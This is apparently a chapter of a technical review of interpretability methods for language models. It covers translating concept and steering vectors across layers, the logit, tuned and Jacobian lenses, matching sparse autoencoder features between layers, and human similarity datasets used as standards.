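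Translated detectors kept 81 to 91 percent of the target's performance, and translated steering vectors 44 to 93 percent. These results are not enough to conclude that detectors translate better in general. The detection score is compressed near its maximum. When performance was measured by the distance between the two groups' scores relative to their spread, which has no such ceiling, detectors kept 65 to 79 percent. The maps also explained only 13 to 47 percent of the variation in the target's activations on texts about truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 48 to 70 percent on neutral text, so this poorer fit may account for part of the loss in steering. The twelve combinations also come from only three models. Translation between layers of one model should be easier, since the layers share a residual stream, but these results do not measure it.

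### One rotation for many concepts

Oskin tested rotations between neighbouring layers within the same model. Oskin trained nine models, each with 12 layers of width 768 and 125 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Four were unusable, and Oskin reports averages for the other five. Each rotation was computed from about 250,000 activations of ordinary tokens, without concept labels.

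Applying this rotation to one layer's concept directions predicted the next layer's with an R² of 0.93, where R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains. Leaving the directions unchanged gave 0.76. The whole set of concepts turned by about 29 degrees per layer. For vectors of equal length, an R² of 0.76 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees between prediction and target, and an R² of 0.93 to about 15 degrees. The shared rotation therefore removes about half of the angle between a concept's directions in neighbouring layers. A good part of the change in "striped" measured by a plain cosine would then be common to all concepts.

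The remaining 15-degree error could add up over several layers. If the errors at successive layers are unrelated, a vector translated through six layers would have a cosine of about 0.81 with the true vector, or an angle of about 36 degrees.

Oskin does not say how many concepts the test included or which method produced their directions. The result is less surprising if each concept direction is an average of token activations, because a map that fits the tokens should then fit the averages too. It may fit the averages better, since averaging cancels out whatever is peculiar to single tokens.

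A rotation describes the movement of the concept set over one layer well, with an R² of 0.93, but it describes the change in a token's whole activation over several layers badly. In the same paper, the best rotation explains only 0.38 of the change in individual tokens' activations between layers 8 and 11, where the next-word prediction takes its final form, and 0.33 between layers 1 and 6. The measure can detect a rotation, because it returned 1.00 when Oskin inserted one between two layers. Activations also grew by a factor of 1.59 over the earlier range and 1.74 over the later one, and a rotation cannot change an activation's length.

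The rotation also needs no special mechanism. If a layer's output is approximately Ax, the residual stream adds it to the input x, so the layer map is M = I + A. If A = diag(1, 0), the map is diag(2, 1), which stretches without rotating. If A instead has the rows (0, −0.55) and (0.55, 0), the map rotates every vector by 29 degrees and lengthens it by 14 percent. The rotation comes from the antisymmetric part of A, in which the first axis's effect on the second is the negative of the second's effect on the first. Oskin found that the ratio of this part's size to that of the whole of A was about 0.68, close to the 0.71 of a random matrix. Almost any layer with an output of suitable size would rotate the concept set, so the rotation is not evidence that the model rotates concepts for some purpose.

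The evidence comes from one model design at one small size, and it depends on fitting the map by least squares or rotation. When Oskin replaced the real activations with normally distributed ones, for which least squares and the average derivative nearly agree, the antisymmetric part of A changed direction by about 65 degrees. The average derivative might therefore turn the concepts in quite different directions than the fitted map does.

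### Reading a middle layer as words

Maps to the last layer have an additional use, because the unembedding matrix W_U can turn their results into words. The logit lens, which Billa used to predict where steering works, is the identity map to the last layer:

scores = W_U norm(h_l),

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding. One can also apply W_U directly to a concept vector v. Each word's score is then the dot product of v with that word's unembedding vector, which is a reading direction at the last layer. The words at the top of the list are those that v would promote if it reached the end of the network unchanged.

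The logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to the activations of earlier layers, often fails to give useful predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often returned the input word itself in more than half of the layers, as would be expected if the word's embedding dominates the running sum of layer outputs. The lens also favours some words regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from those of the last layer by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

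Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens replaces the identity with an affine map for each layer:

scores = W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l).

Training starts from the identity and adjusts A_l and b_l until the predicted distribution over words is as close as possible to the model's final one. This takes about 66 million tokens of text per model. The resulting predictions were much less biased and more accurate. A map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually also worked at nearby layers, and the loss from using it at another layer was larger when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (rank correlation −0.78). Adjacent layers therefore need similar translations, which agrees with the modest turn per layer that Oskin reported.

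In the same year, Din and colleagues proposed linear shortcuts, learned linear maps from one layer to another that skip the layers in between. Belrose and colleagues describe the method as relatively similar to their own.

The tuned lens is trained only on next-word prediction, which makes it weaker as a translator for concept vectors. Its map can send any part of an activation that does not affect this prediction almost anywhere. The training also rewards the map for producing the answer early. If a model has to compute 3² − 2, a tuned lens scores best by producing "seven" as soon as the activation makes the answer predictable, even at a layer where the model has only computed nine.

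In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues report that the tuned lens does skip ahead in this way, and they consider it less useful than the logit lens for studying intermediate steps. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), repeats the criticism but relies on their paper for evidence. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) tested the tuned lens differently, with mixed results. It used tuned-lens maps to put all layers into common axes before training one sparse autoencoder on them. If the maps translated features well, each feature should be active at more layers than it was without them. Activity did spread over more layers for single tokens, but it was more concentrated when all tokens were taken together.

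Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use the average derivative instead. For each layer l they compute

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

over 1,000 prompts, all tokens t, and all tokens t′ from t onwards. Including later tokens means that the map also covers words the model might say further on. The scores are W_U norm(J_l h_l), and setting J_l to the identity gives the logit lens.

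This Jacobian lens has one vector per word at every layer. If u is the word's unembedding vector, then

u · (J_l v) = (J_lᵀ u) · v,

so J_lᵀu is the reading direction for the word at layer l. Carrying a reading direction backwards takes only the transpose of the forward map, so the difficulty of inverting a fitted map doesn't arise.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think about 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers the rest of the word being copied. The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

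Gurnee and colleagues also add J_lᵀu to activations, which uses a reading direction as a writing direction. One justification is that, leaving the final normalisation aside, a small step along J_lᵀu raises the word's average score more than any other step of the same length. The best direction depends on how length is measured, so changing the units of the axes would change it. To test the vectors, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then replaced the vector for its choice with the vector for another item in its activations. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials.

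They repeated the experiment with ordinary concept vectors. To compute each one, they took the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a sum of up to 16 Jacobian-lens vectors and a remainder. The sum accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance, but swapping along it succeeded in 59 percent of trials. Swapping along the remainder, scaled to the same size, succeeded in only 5 percent.

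This result shows that cosine similarity can be misleading in comparisons between layers. A translation that lost the small part and kept everything else would still have a nearly perfect cosine of about 0.97 with the correct vector, even though it had lost most of what the model needs to name the concept.

### How to test a layer map

A map that fits its own training texts well may still translate concepts badly. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, one map explained 56 percent of the variation on neutral text but only 16 percent on texts about truthfulness. Researchers should therefore fit the map on texts that aren't about the concepts being tested, and separately report R², the share of variation explained, on texts that are.

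A more direct check is to translate the early vector for each held-out concept and compare it with the vector computed at the later layer. The two vectors should come from different examples. Estimation noise limits even a perfect map to a cosine similarity of about √(r₁ r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the self-similarities of the two vectors. The translated vector for "striped" should also be closer to the later vector for "striped" than to those for "dotted" and every other concept. If all translated vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with all later ones, the map captures only a direction that the concepts share.

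The score also needs a baseline. For neighbouring layers, leaving the vector unchanged is a harder baseline to beat than a random map. If a vector turns by 29 degrees from one layer to the next, the original vector has a cosine of 0.87 with the result, while a copy turned by 29 degrees in a random direction has a cosine of 0.76. A map that beats random rotations of the same size may therefore still do worse than leaving the vector unchanged.

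For distant layers, where the unchanged vector scores near 0, a random rotation is too weak a baseline because its output does not favour the axes along which the later layer varies most. A better baseline pairs each input's early activation with a different input's later activation and refits the map. This map contains no information about which directions correspond, but its outputs still tend towards the later layer's high-variance axes, as a real map's do. Sadeghi and Becker used permuted labels, which test instead whether the agreement is specific to the concept.

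Finally, one can test the translated vector by steering with it, adding v at the earlier layer in one run and Mv at the later layer in another, then comparing how the output changes. Steering with the later layer's own concept vector shows how large an effect to expect, and steering with a random direction that disturbs unrelated text equally shows how much of the effect any comparable change would produce. In a transformer, even a good translation may not match the original exactly, because adding v at layer 5, for example, also changes what layers 6 to 20 pass on to later tokens, which adding Mv at layer 20 cannot reproduce.

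A translated concept vector can steer a model even when it has low cosine similarity with the model's own vector for that concept. When Sadeghi and Becker translated the difference-of-means vector for sentiment into Gemma, the resulting vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, no better than with shuffled labels. But they steered Gemma about 70 percent as strongly as its own vector did. Differences along axes that do not represent the concept probably lower the cosine without affecting steering much.

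Averaging over concepts can also hide failures. Chen and colleagues took steering vectors that change the language of a model's answers and translated them from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. The translated vectors worked about as well as the larger model's own for some languages but had almost no effect for others.

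## Matching automatically found features across layers

A "striped" vector from layer 5 and one from layer 20 belong together because a researcher computed both from the same labelled images. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have no such link. Researchers usually train a separate SAE at each layer, without labels, and the order of its features is arbitrary, so feature 100 at layer 12 has no particular relation to feature 100 at layer 13. To follow a feature through the network, researchers need a rule for choosing its counterpart from thousands of features at the next layer and for deciding when it has none. No list of correct pairs exists, so they have to test each rule indirectly.

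### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE converts an activation h into a long list z of feature strengths and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training usually minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ · (a penalty on active features),

where λ sets how strongly training favours few active features. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. One common version, JumpReLU, keeps a feature's strength only if it exceeds a learned threshold θ. Another, TopK, keeps the K largest strengths.

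A feature's reading direction is its row of W_enc, and its writing direction is its column of W_dec. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) argue that a feature is the pair of both, since either can carry meaning without the other. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many reading directions pointed to a coherent group of input words, but hardly any writing directions pointed to a coherent group of output words. By the last layer, more than half of the writing directions did, and the reading directions no longer pointed to input words. A rule that compares only writing directions could therefore miss similarities between early features in Llama. In two Gemma 2 models, the two directions gave similar results at all depths.

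### A small assignment

Suppose one layer has features for "evidence", "court" and "panic", and the next has "court evidence", "scientific evidence" and "panic". The table gives the squared distances between their writing directions. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them.

| | Court evidence | Scientific evidence | Panic |
|---|---|---|---|
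| Evidence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Court | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Panic | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

A greedy rule starts with the closest pair, "evidence" and "court evidence" (0.2), and then pairs the two "panic" features (0.6). That leaves "court" with "scientific evidence" (1.6), for a total of 2.4. The optimal assignment pairs "evidence" with "scientific evidence" (0.4), "court" with "court evidence" (0.4) and "panic" with "panic" (0.6), for a total of 1.4.

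Neither solution shows that "evidence" has split in two. One can instead match each later feature to its nearest earlier feature, even if that earlier feature already has a match. Both kinds of evidence are then matched to "evidence", and the total is 1.2. However, this rule does not connect "court" to "court evidence".

### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, use the optimal one-to-one assignment. Their method, SAE Match, needs only the weights of the two SAEs and no text. It first folds each feature's threshold θ into its weights by dividing the reading direction and its bias by θ, multiplying the writing direction by θ, and setting the threshold to 1. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged. For example, a feature with threshold 3, strength 6 and writing direction d adds 6d to the reconstruction. After folding, its strength is 2 and its writing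 direction is 3d, so it still adds 6d.

SAE Match then looks for the pairing π that minimises the sum of squared distances between matched weights. For the writing directions, this sum is

Σ_i |θ_i d_i − θ′_π(i) d′_π(i)|²,

where the primes mark the later layer. Every feature appears exactly once in any pairing, so the squared lengths always add up to the same total. If all the d's have length 1, minimising the distance is therefore the same as maximising

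Σ_i θ_i θ′_π(i) cos(d_i, d′_π(i)).

Folding thus gives more weight to features with high thresholds. Balagansky and colleagues introduced it because activations grow longer from layer to layer and the thresholds grow with them. But if all the later thresholds doubled, the sum would double and the best pairing would stay the same. For writing directions, folding can therefore change the pairing only if thresholds differ within a layer. The full method also compares reading directions and biases, and folding changes how much each kind of weight counts in that combined comparison.

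The main tests used Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer language model, with public SAEs of about 16,000 features per layer. Balagansky and colleagues report that folding lowered the squared distance between matched weights, but they measured this distance after folding, and matching with folded weights minimises that same distance. Better evidence comes from comparing the features' meanings. The website Neuronpedia publishes automatically generated descriptions of what activates each feature, and a second language model rated whether the descriptions of two matched features meant the same. It made about 1,600 ratings, for 100 chains of features across 16 layers. With folding, the ratings improved and matched features were active together more often.

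Almost no matches in the first layers were rated "same", and the share began to rise after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the early failures mostly to the SAEs. The average number of active features per token varies between 59 and 141 in the first five layers, but stays between 68 and 83 in most later layers. When they chose SAEs with more similar averages, the matched features predicted the next layer better. From layer 10 onwards, similarity of meaning declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers.

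Balagansky and colleagues also tested matches by skipping a layer. They encoded the activation at layer t, passed each feature's strength to its match at layer t + 1, and decoded the result with the later layer's SAE. After layer 10, this raised the model's prediction error only slightly. However, skipping a layer may have little effect even without matching, because the residual stream carries most of the activation forward. As a baseline, they reconstructed the activation at layer t with its own SAE and passed it on as if it were the next layer's. The matched features at best equalled this baseline, and in a separate test on layers 20 and 21 they gave a higher prediction error. The small increase in error is therefore weak evidence that the matches are correct.

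### Feature flow

Two of the researchers behind SAE Match later dropped the one-to-one rule. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, match each feature to the one whose writing direction has the highest cosine with its own:

match(i) = the feature k with the largest d_i · d′_k.

They work backwards from a later layer, so several features can share a predecessor. They also look for predecessors inside the layer. A transformer layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network (MLP), which processes each token separately. With SAEs trained on the output of each module, one can ask where a feature came from:

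| Best match in the previous residual stream | Best match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High cosine | Low cosine | Carried over unchanged |
| High cosine | High cosine | Carried over and modified |
| Low cosine | High cosine | Newly created in this layer |
| Low cosine | Low cosine | Unknown |

Joining the matches of successive layers gives a chain, or flow graph. One chain in Gemma 2 2B ends at layer 24 in a feature for particle physics and the Standard Model. Traced backwards, its features still concern particle physics as far as layer 7. The layer 7 feature has a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and classification, but only 0.3 with its predecessor at layer 6, which responds to dark matter detection. At layer 0, the chain reaches a feature that Neuronpedia describes as neglect or care in family relationships. The nearest-neighbour rule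 always returns some feature, so researchers have to decide where a chain actually begins.

For that decision, the null baseline is the highest cosine that chance would produce among all candidates. In this model's residual stream, which has width 2,304, the largest of 16,000 random cosines would be about 0.08, and unrelated real features would probably score higher. When building graphs for steering, Laptev and colleagues cut the chain where the cosine with the previous residual stream fell below 0.5, but they kept matches in the modules down to 0.15, which is much closer to chance.

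They also tested whether a match has a causal effect. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they removed an active predecessor from the activation and checked whether the later feature switched off. Removing the nearest predecessor worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five nearest, so ranking by cosine similarity is informative even among close candidates. But when they ran the model on four kinds of text, the most common case was an active feature with no active predecessor. They suggest that such features may be active sporadically, or that the matching is wrong.

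In a steering test, Laptev and colleagues suppressed scientific topics in the model's continuations of a sentence about theoretical physics. Removing whole chains of matched features suppressed the topic better than removing only the ten starting features. A language model judged the suppression and also rated coherence. But removing whole chains removes more features, which could have a larger effect even if the matches were poor. Separating the two explanations would require removing the same number of related features that are not on the chains.

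Laptev and colleagues compared their rule with SAE Match at layers 14 and 15. The nearest neighbours predicted the later activation better than the one-to-one assignments did. Part of this advantage may arise because letting several features share a match can only reduce the distances. Folding had almost no effect on which pairs SAE Match found, except when the comparison included the encoder's biases. It did help convert the strength of an early feature into that of its match, where the difference in scale between layers matters.

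### Matching by activation

Features can also change direction between layers while responding to the same text. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) therefore compare when features are active, much as one correlates the responses of two vectors for a named concept. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, using SAEs with 24,576 features per layer. They then correlated the activation strengths of every pair of features in neighbouring layers.

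They count a feature as passed through if its correlation with some feature at the next layer is at least 0.95. One chain for "panic" runs from layer 0 to layer 6 with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But more than half of the features had no such successor, and in later layers about 80 percent had none. SAE Match, by contrast, found better matches in later layers. The two results need not conflict, since the models differ and a correlation of 0.95 is a much stricter test than a similar description.

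A feature that splits fails this test even if its successors together respond to exactly the same tokens. Suppose "evidence" is active on 200 tokens of a very large text, "court evidence" on 100 of those and "scientific evidence" on the other 100. If every feature is either on or off, the correlation between "evidence" and each successor is about 100/√(200 · 100), or 0.71. The test therefore counts "evidence" as having disappeared and both successors as new.

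Balcells and colleagues use two more scores that can reveal such cases. Sufficiency is how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is, and necessity is how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is. In the example, each successor has a sufficiency of 0.5 and a necessity of 1, so it covers part of what the "evidence" feature covered. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, a feature at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in courts, economics and science, while a feature at layer 4 responds only to evidence in court.

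The same scores help to find features that combine others. A layer-2 feature for Estonia has a necessity of at least 0.999 with each of two layer-1 features, one for places in the Baltic region and one mainly for names connected with Estonia. Balcells and colleagues compare this to a logical AND. High necessity implies only that both layer-1 features are active whenever the Estonia feature is. Establishing an AND would also require checking that the Estonia feature is active whenever both layer-1 features are.

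Balcells and colleagues also checked whether features that seem to disappear are still present in the activation but missing from the next SAE. If so, the features' directions should show up in the part of the activation that this SAE fails to reconstruct, but the researchers found no sign of this. The next SAE may still rebuild the same information from other features, and the researchers suggest that the original features may have split or merged.

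Matching by activation needs a lot of text because features are rarely active. Even with 10 million tokens, 86 percent of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 were active together at most ten times. Correlation is also only a rough guide to how much one feature influences another. When Balcells and colleagues switched off earlier features, the effect on later ones correlated only weakly with the score. They also tried cosine similarity but dropped it after unpromising early results, whereas Laptev and colleagues found it useful in Gemma.

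### Optimal transport

Correlation treats two features as unrelated if they respond to different words with similar meanings. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, avoid this by measuring how far apart the words are. For each feature they collect the K tokens on which it is most active and give each a weight in proportion to the feature's strength, so that the weights add up to 1. They then represent the tokens of both features by the model's activations at a single layer, which works even if the two layers have different widths. The distance between features i and j is the lowest cost of turning one set of weights into the other:

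D(i, j) = min Σ_pq π_pq c_pq.

Here c_pq is the distance between token p of the first feature and token q of the second, and π_pq is the weight moved from p to q. The amounts moved out of each p must add up to p's weight, and likewise for the amounts moved into each q.

For example, suppose one feature has weights of 0.75 on "lamb" and 0.25 on "sheep", another has 0.25 and 0.75, and the distance between the two words is 1. Moving a weight of 0.5 from "lamb" to "sheep" makes the first feature match the second, so the distance between the features is 0.5. A third feature active only on "ewe" shares no token with either, but it is still close to the second feature if "ewe" is close to "sheep".

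Cao and colleagues tested 100 features for each pair of layers in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. A language model described the features from the tokens that activate them and then judged whether the descriptions of matched features were similar. The table gives the percentage it judged similar:

| Model and layers | Optimal transport | Feature flow | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
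| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

In GPT-2, the differences from feature flow are small, and with 100 features they could be due to chance. The large differences are all in Gemma, where the SAEs are trained on MLP outputs instead of the residual stream. The residual stream already carries a direction forward from one layer to the next, so the next layer's MLP doesn't have to write it again. This may explain why comparing writing directions did so badly in Gemma, so the Gemma results do not apply to the residual stream, for which SAE Match and feature flow were mainly developed.

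The judge may also be biased towards optimal transport, because the judge relies on descriptions of the most activating tokens, and optimal transport matches features by those same tokens. An independent check, which replaced features with their matches and measured the model's prediction error, found little difference between the methods. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, the error ranged from 2.74774 to 2.74784 for the three methods in the table, and feature flow had the lowest.

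A test with people is more convincing. Cao and colleagues ran Gemma on all sums of two one-digit numbers and plotted which sums activated each feature of one layer. For example, a feature for "the first number is 5" appears as a single row in a ten-by-ten grid. Volunteers ranked the matches from optimal transport well above those from other methods, without knowing which method had proposed each match. This is evidence that optimal transport can distinguish fine shades of meaning, though the test covered only one layer and one kind of feature.

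The same experiments suggest that long chains of matches can be unreliable. In GPT-2, feature flow matched 20.0 percent of features correctly when it compared layers 5 and 11 directly, but only 7.8 percent when it joined six matches between neighbouring layers. This is close to the 8 percent (0.662⁶) expected if each step is right 66.2 percent of the time and one wrong step makes the final match wrong. Chaining had less consistent effects in Gemma.

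### Training across layers

One can also avoid the matching problem by training the layers' features together. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, reads from several layers at once and reconstructs all of them from one list of strengths:

z = σ(Σ_l W_enc,l h_l + b)

ĥ_l = W_dec,l z + b_l

Feature i is then the same feature at every layer, but it has a separate writing direction at each one. The cosine between its directions at layers 5 and 20 measures how much the direction changes between those layers, and the length of each direction measures how strongly the feature is present at that layer. However, z has only one strength per feature for the whole network, so a single crosscoder feature can't capture a concept that emerges at layer 8 for some inputs and at layer 15 for others.

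A multi-layer SAE applies the same encoder and decoder to each layer's activation separately, so a feature can be active at one layer and inactive at the next, but its direction is the same at every layer. If a concept's direction changes between layers, the SAE needs several features to represent it. This is why *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* tried to map the layers' activations to a common basis first.

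Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, let every layer have its own features but train them to predict one another. Training has two phases. In the first, each layer's encoder and decoder learn to predict the next layer's activation from 64 active features. The second phase allows only 32 and proceeds backwards. The last layer's features learn to preserve the model's output. At every earlier layer t, the method predicts the next activation, encodes this prediction with the next layer's encoder to get ẑ_{t+1}, and minimises

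|ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}|²,

where z_{t+1} contains the strengths computed from the real activation. The next layer's weights stay fixed during this step.

Kaneko and colleagues measure how clearly a feature continues into the next layer by taking the dot product of its writing direction with the reading direction of every feature there. They then add up the absolute values and compute the share that comes from the five largest. In GPT-2 Large, the share was 0.545 for sparse-to-sparse learning, 0.374 for crosscoders and 0.231 for ordinary SAEs. It was lowest, at 0.207, when all layers shared one encoder. Sparse-to-sparse learning had the highest share in all eight models, which range from 124 million to about 2 billion parameters.

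These shares are surprisingly high. GPT-2 Large's activations have 1,280 dimensions, and this study uses 20,480 features per layer. If unrelated features behaved like random directions of equal length, five perfect matches would account for only about 1 percent of the total. A share of 23 or 55 percent is possible only if most features are far closer to perpendicular than random directions are, or if a few reading directions are so long that they make up much of the total in every comparison. In the second case, a high share would not indicate a match.

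Kaneko and colleagues rely more on tests of the features' effects, because their training partly optimises what this score measures. In seven of eight models, removing their method's most active features changed the output more than removing those of the strongest rival method. They also steered sentiment and truthfulness, holding the change to the output distribution equal across methods. Sparse-to-sparse learning had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2 Medium, it shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.186, compared with 0.167 for crosscoders and 0.139 for ordinary SAEs. These results show that the features are useful for steering, but they don't test whether a given pair of features represents the same concept. On that question, the paper offers 20 chains and a preliminary check by language models. In one chain, a feature for positive evaluations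 keeps a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. In another, a feature for speech splits into one for what someone said and one for who said it.

### Different seeds, different features

All these methods assume that an SAE finds features that belong to the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features appeared under both seeds. They found that features depended on the seed in three language models, and more so for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activation space but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

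If two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same layer share only 30 percent of their features, most features would lack a match at the next layer even if the model changed nothing in between. Agreement between seeds at one layer is therefore the baseline for judging agreement between layers. If 25 percent of features matched across layers and 30 percent across seeds, the change of layer would explain little of the loss. None of the counts of vanished features above includes this comparison.

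Unstable features may still describe something stable. Suppose one SAE finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). No direction from the first SAE has a cosine above 0.71 with any direction from the second, yet both SAEs' directions span the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) argues that features that differ between seeds often reflect subspaces that recur. If so, matching groups of features across layers would make more sense than matching single features. The disagreement between seeds also doesn't seem to come from the matching rule, since nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching selected almost the same features as shared (overlap of 0.978 out of 1).

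Another option is to combine several SAEs trained from different random seeds. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that averaging their reconstructions is equivalent to using one SAE that contains all their features, each scaled down. The combined dictionary is less likely to miss a direction by chance. But it contains near-copies of every feature the SAEs share, and a one-to-one assignment can pair those copies arbitrarily or match a leftover copy to an unrelated feature.

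Training across layers removes the need to match features afterwards, but the features still depend on the random seed. Kaneko and colleagues averaged their scores over five seeds, which shows that the scores are reproducible, but not that a second run would produce the same chain for positive evaluations or split the speech feature in the same way.

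## Obtaining a human standard of similarity

Two layers can have identical similarity tables and still both place "cat" closer to "truck" than to "dog". To find out whether a table reflects what the words mean, researchers compare it with a table built from people's judgments. They collect these judgments in several ways, and two concepts can be close in one human table but far apart in another.

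### Similar or only related

The simplest method is to ask people to rate pairs of words. In WordSim-353, a 2001 set of 353 word pairs, raters gave "coffee" and "cup" 6.8 out of 10, more than "car" and "train". Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) object in *SimLex-999* that coffee and cups have almost nothing in common, since coffee is a drink or a plant and a cup is a solid object, while cars and trains share a function, materials, wheels and windows. They call "coffee" and "cup" related (or associated) but not similar. The raters had followed their instructions, which asked for a "similarity score" on a scale from "totally unrelated" to "very closely related" and told them to count opposites as similar.

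For SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues recruited 500 native English speakers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They explained similarity to the raters using synonyms such as "cup" and "mug", and warned that "car" and "tyre" are related but not similar. Each person rated 119 pairs from 0 to 6. Hill and colleagues then excluded 99 people who had failed a check question or agreed poorly with the rest, which left at least 36 raters per pair. Because some people were excluded for disagreeing, the remaining raters agree with each other more than the original group did.

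*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) raises the question of whether a word vector should capture similarity or relatedness. The answer changes how one scores a network. For example, Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAV for "sidewalk" was close to the one for "hedge", which would be an error by the standard of SimLex-999 but reasonable by that of WordSim-353. *SuperSim* (2021) collects ratings of both for the same Swedish word pairs, so one can compare a layer with each.

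### Associations, features and taxonomies

In free association, people see a cue word and write down the first related word that comes to mind. The University of South Florida norms cover about 5,000 cues, each answered by more than ten people, and the strength of a link is the share of people who gave that answer. For "quart", 46 percent wrote "milk". Link strength measures relatedness, and it usually depends on which word is the cue, so building a similarity table requires averaging the two directions. Most pairs of words have a strength of zero, so they can't be ranked against each other.

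Feature lists come closer to measuring similarity. People list the properties of each thing, and the score for two things is the fraction of distinct properties that appear on both lists. If "canary" gets "wings", "sings" and "yellow", and "robin" gets "wings", "sings" and "red breast", they share two of four distinct properties, so the score is 0.5. "Coffee" and "cup" would share hardly any. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) point out that counting exact matches misses synonyms and partial overlap, such as "furry" and "has fur".

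An expert taxonomy needs no participants. The lexicographers who built WordNet placed words in a hierarchy of categories, and one can compute similarity from the positions. A common formula, by Wu and Palmer, is

sim(a, b) = 2 · depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b)),

where c is the most specific category that contains both a and b, and the top of the hierarchy has depth 1. If "thing" divides into "animal" and "vehicle", and these into "cat", "dog" and "car", then "cat" and "dog" score 2 · 2/(3 + 3) = 0.67, and "cat" and "car" score 2 · 1/(3 + 3) = 0.33. A simpler version is 1/(1 + L), where L is the number of steps between the two words. It gives 0.33 and 0.2.

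The Wu-Palmer formula captures only what kind of thing a word refers to. Hill and colleagues report a score of 0.133 for "sheriff" and "police", although a third of people given the word "sheriff" answered "police". Such disagreements are the exception, and across all the associated pairs the Wu-Palmer score and the strength of association had a rank correlation of 0.65. A layer that matches one will therefore usually match the other to some extent.

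### The odd one out

People find it hard to use a rating scale consistently, but choosing among a few objects is easier. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) showed 12,340 online participants photographs of three objects at a time and asked which was the most dissimilar. The objects came from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 objects chosen to represent the nouns of American English. The similarity of two objects is the share of triplets containing both in which people choose the third object as the most dissimilar.

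The third object provides a context for judging how similar the other two are. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people judged chrome similar to moonstone when the third object was paper, but not when it was tin. Averaging over many third objects removes the influence of any single one, though the result still depends on which objects are in the collection.

There are 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects, and Hebart and colleagues collected 4.70 million choices, less than half a percent. To fill in the rest, they fitted a vector x with no negative entries to each object. The predicted probability that people keep i and j together and reject k is

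e^(x_i · x_j) / ( e^(x_i · x_j) + e^(x_i · x_k) + e^(x_j · x_k) ).

If the three dot products are 2, 1 and 1, the probability is 0.58. Training makes the observed choices as likely as possible, with a penalty that pushes entries towards zero. Hebart and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and removed those that stayed below 0.1 for every object. They ran this 72 times and kept the most reproducible result, which had 66 dimensions. One of the researchers then named the dimensions by inspection, for example "plant-related", "green" and "dessert".

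People judged photographs, so the table mixes how things look with what they are, as the dimension "green" shows. This suits an image network better than a language model. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* separates the two for 190 of the objects by asking people explicitly about appearance, function, or where they would find the objects together.

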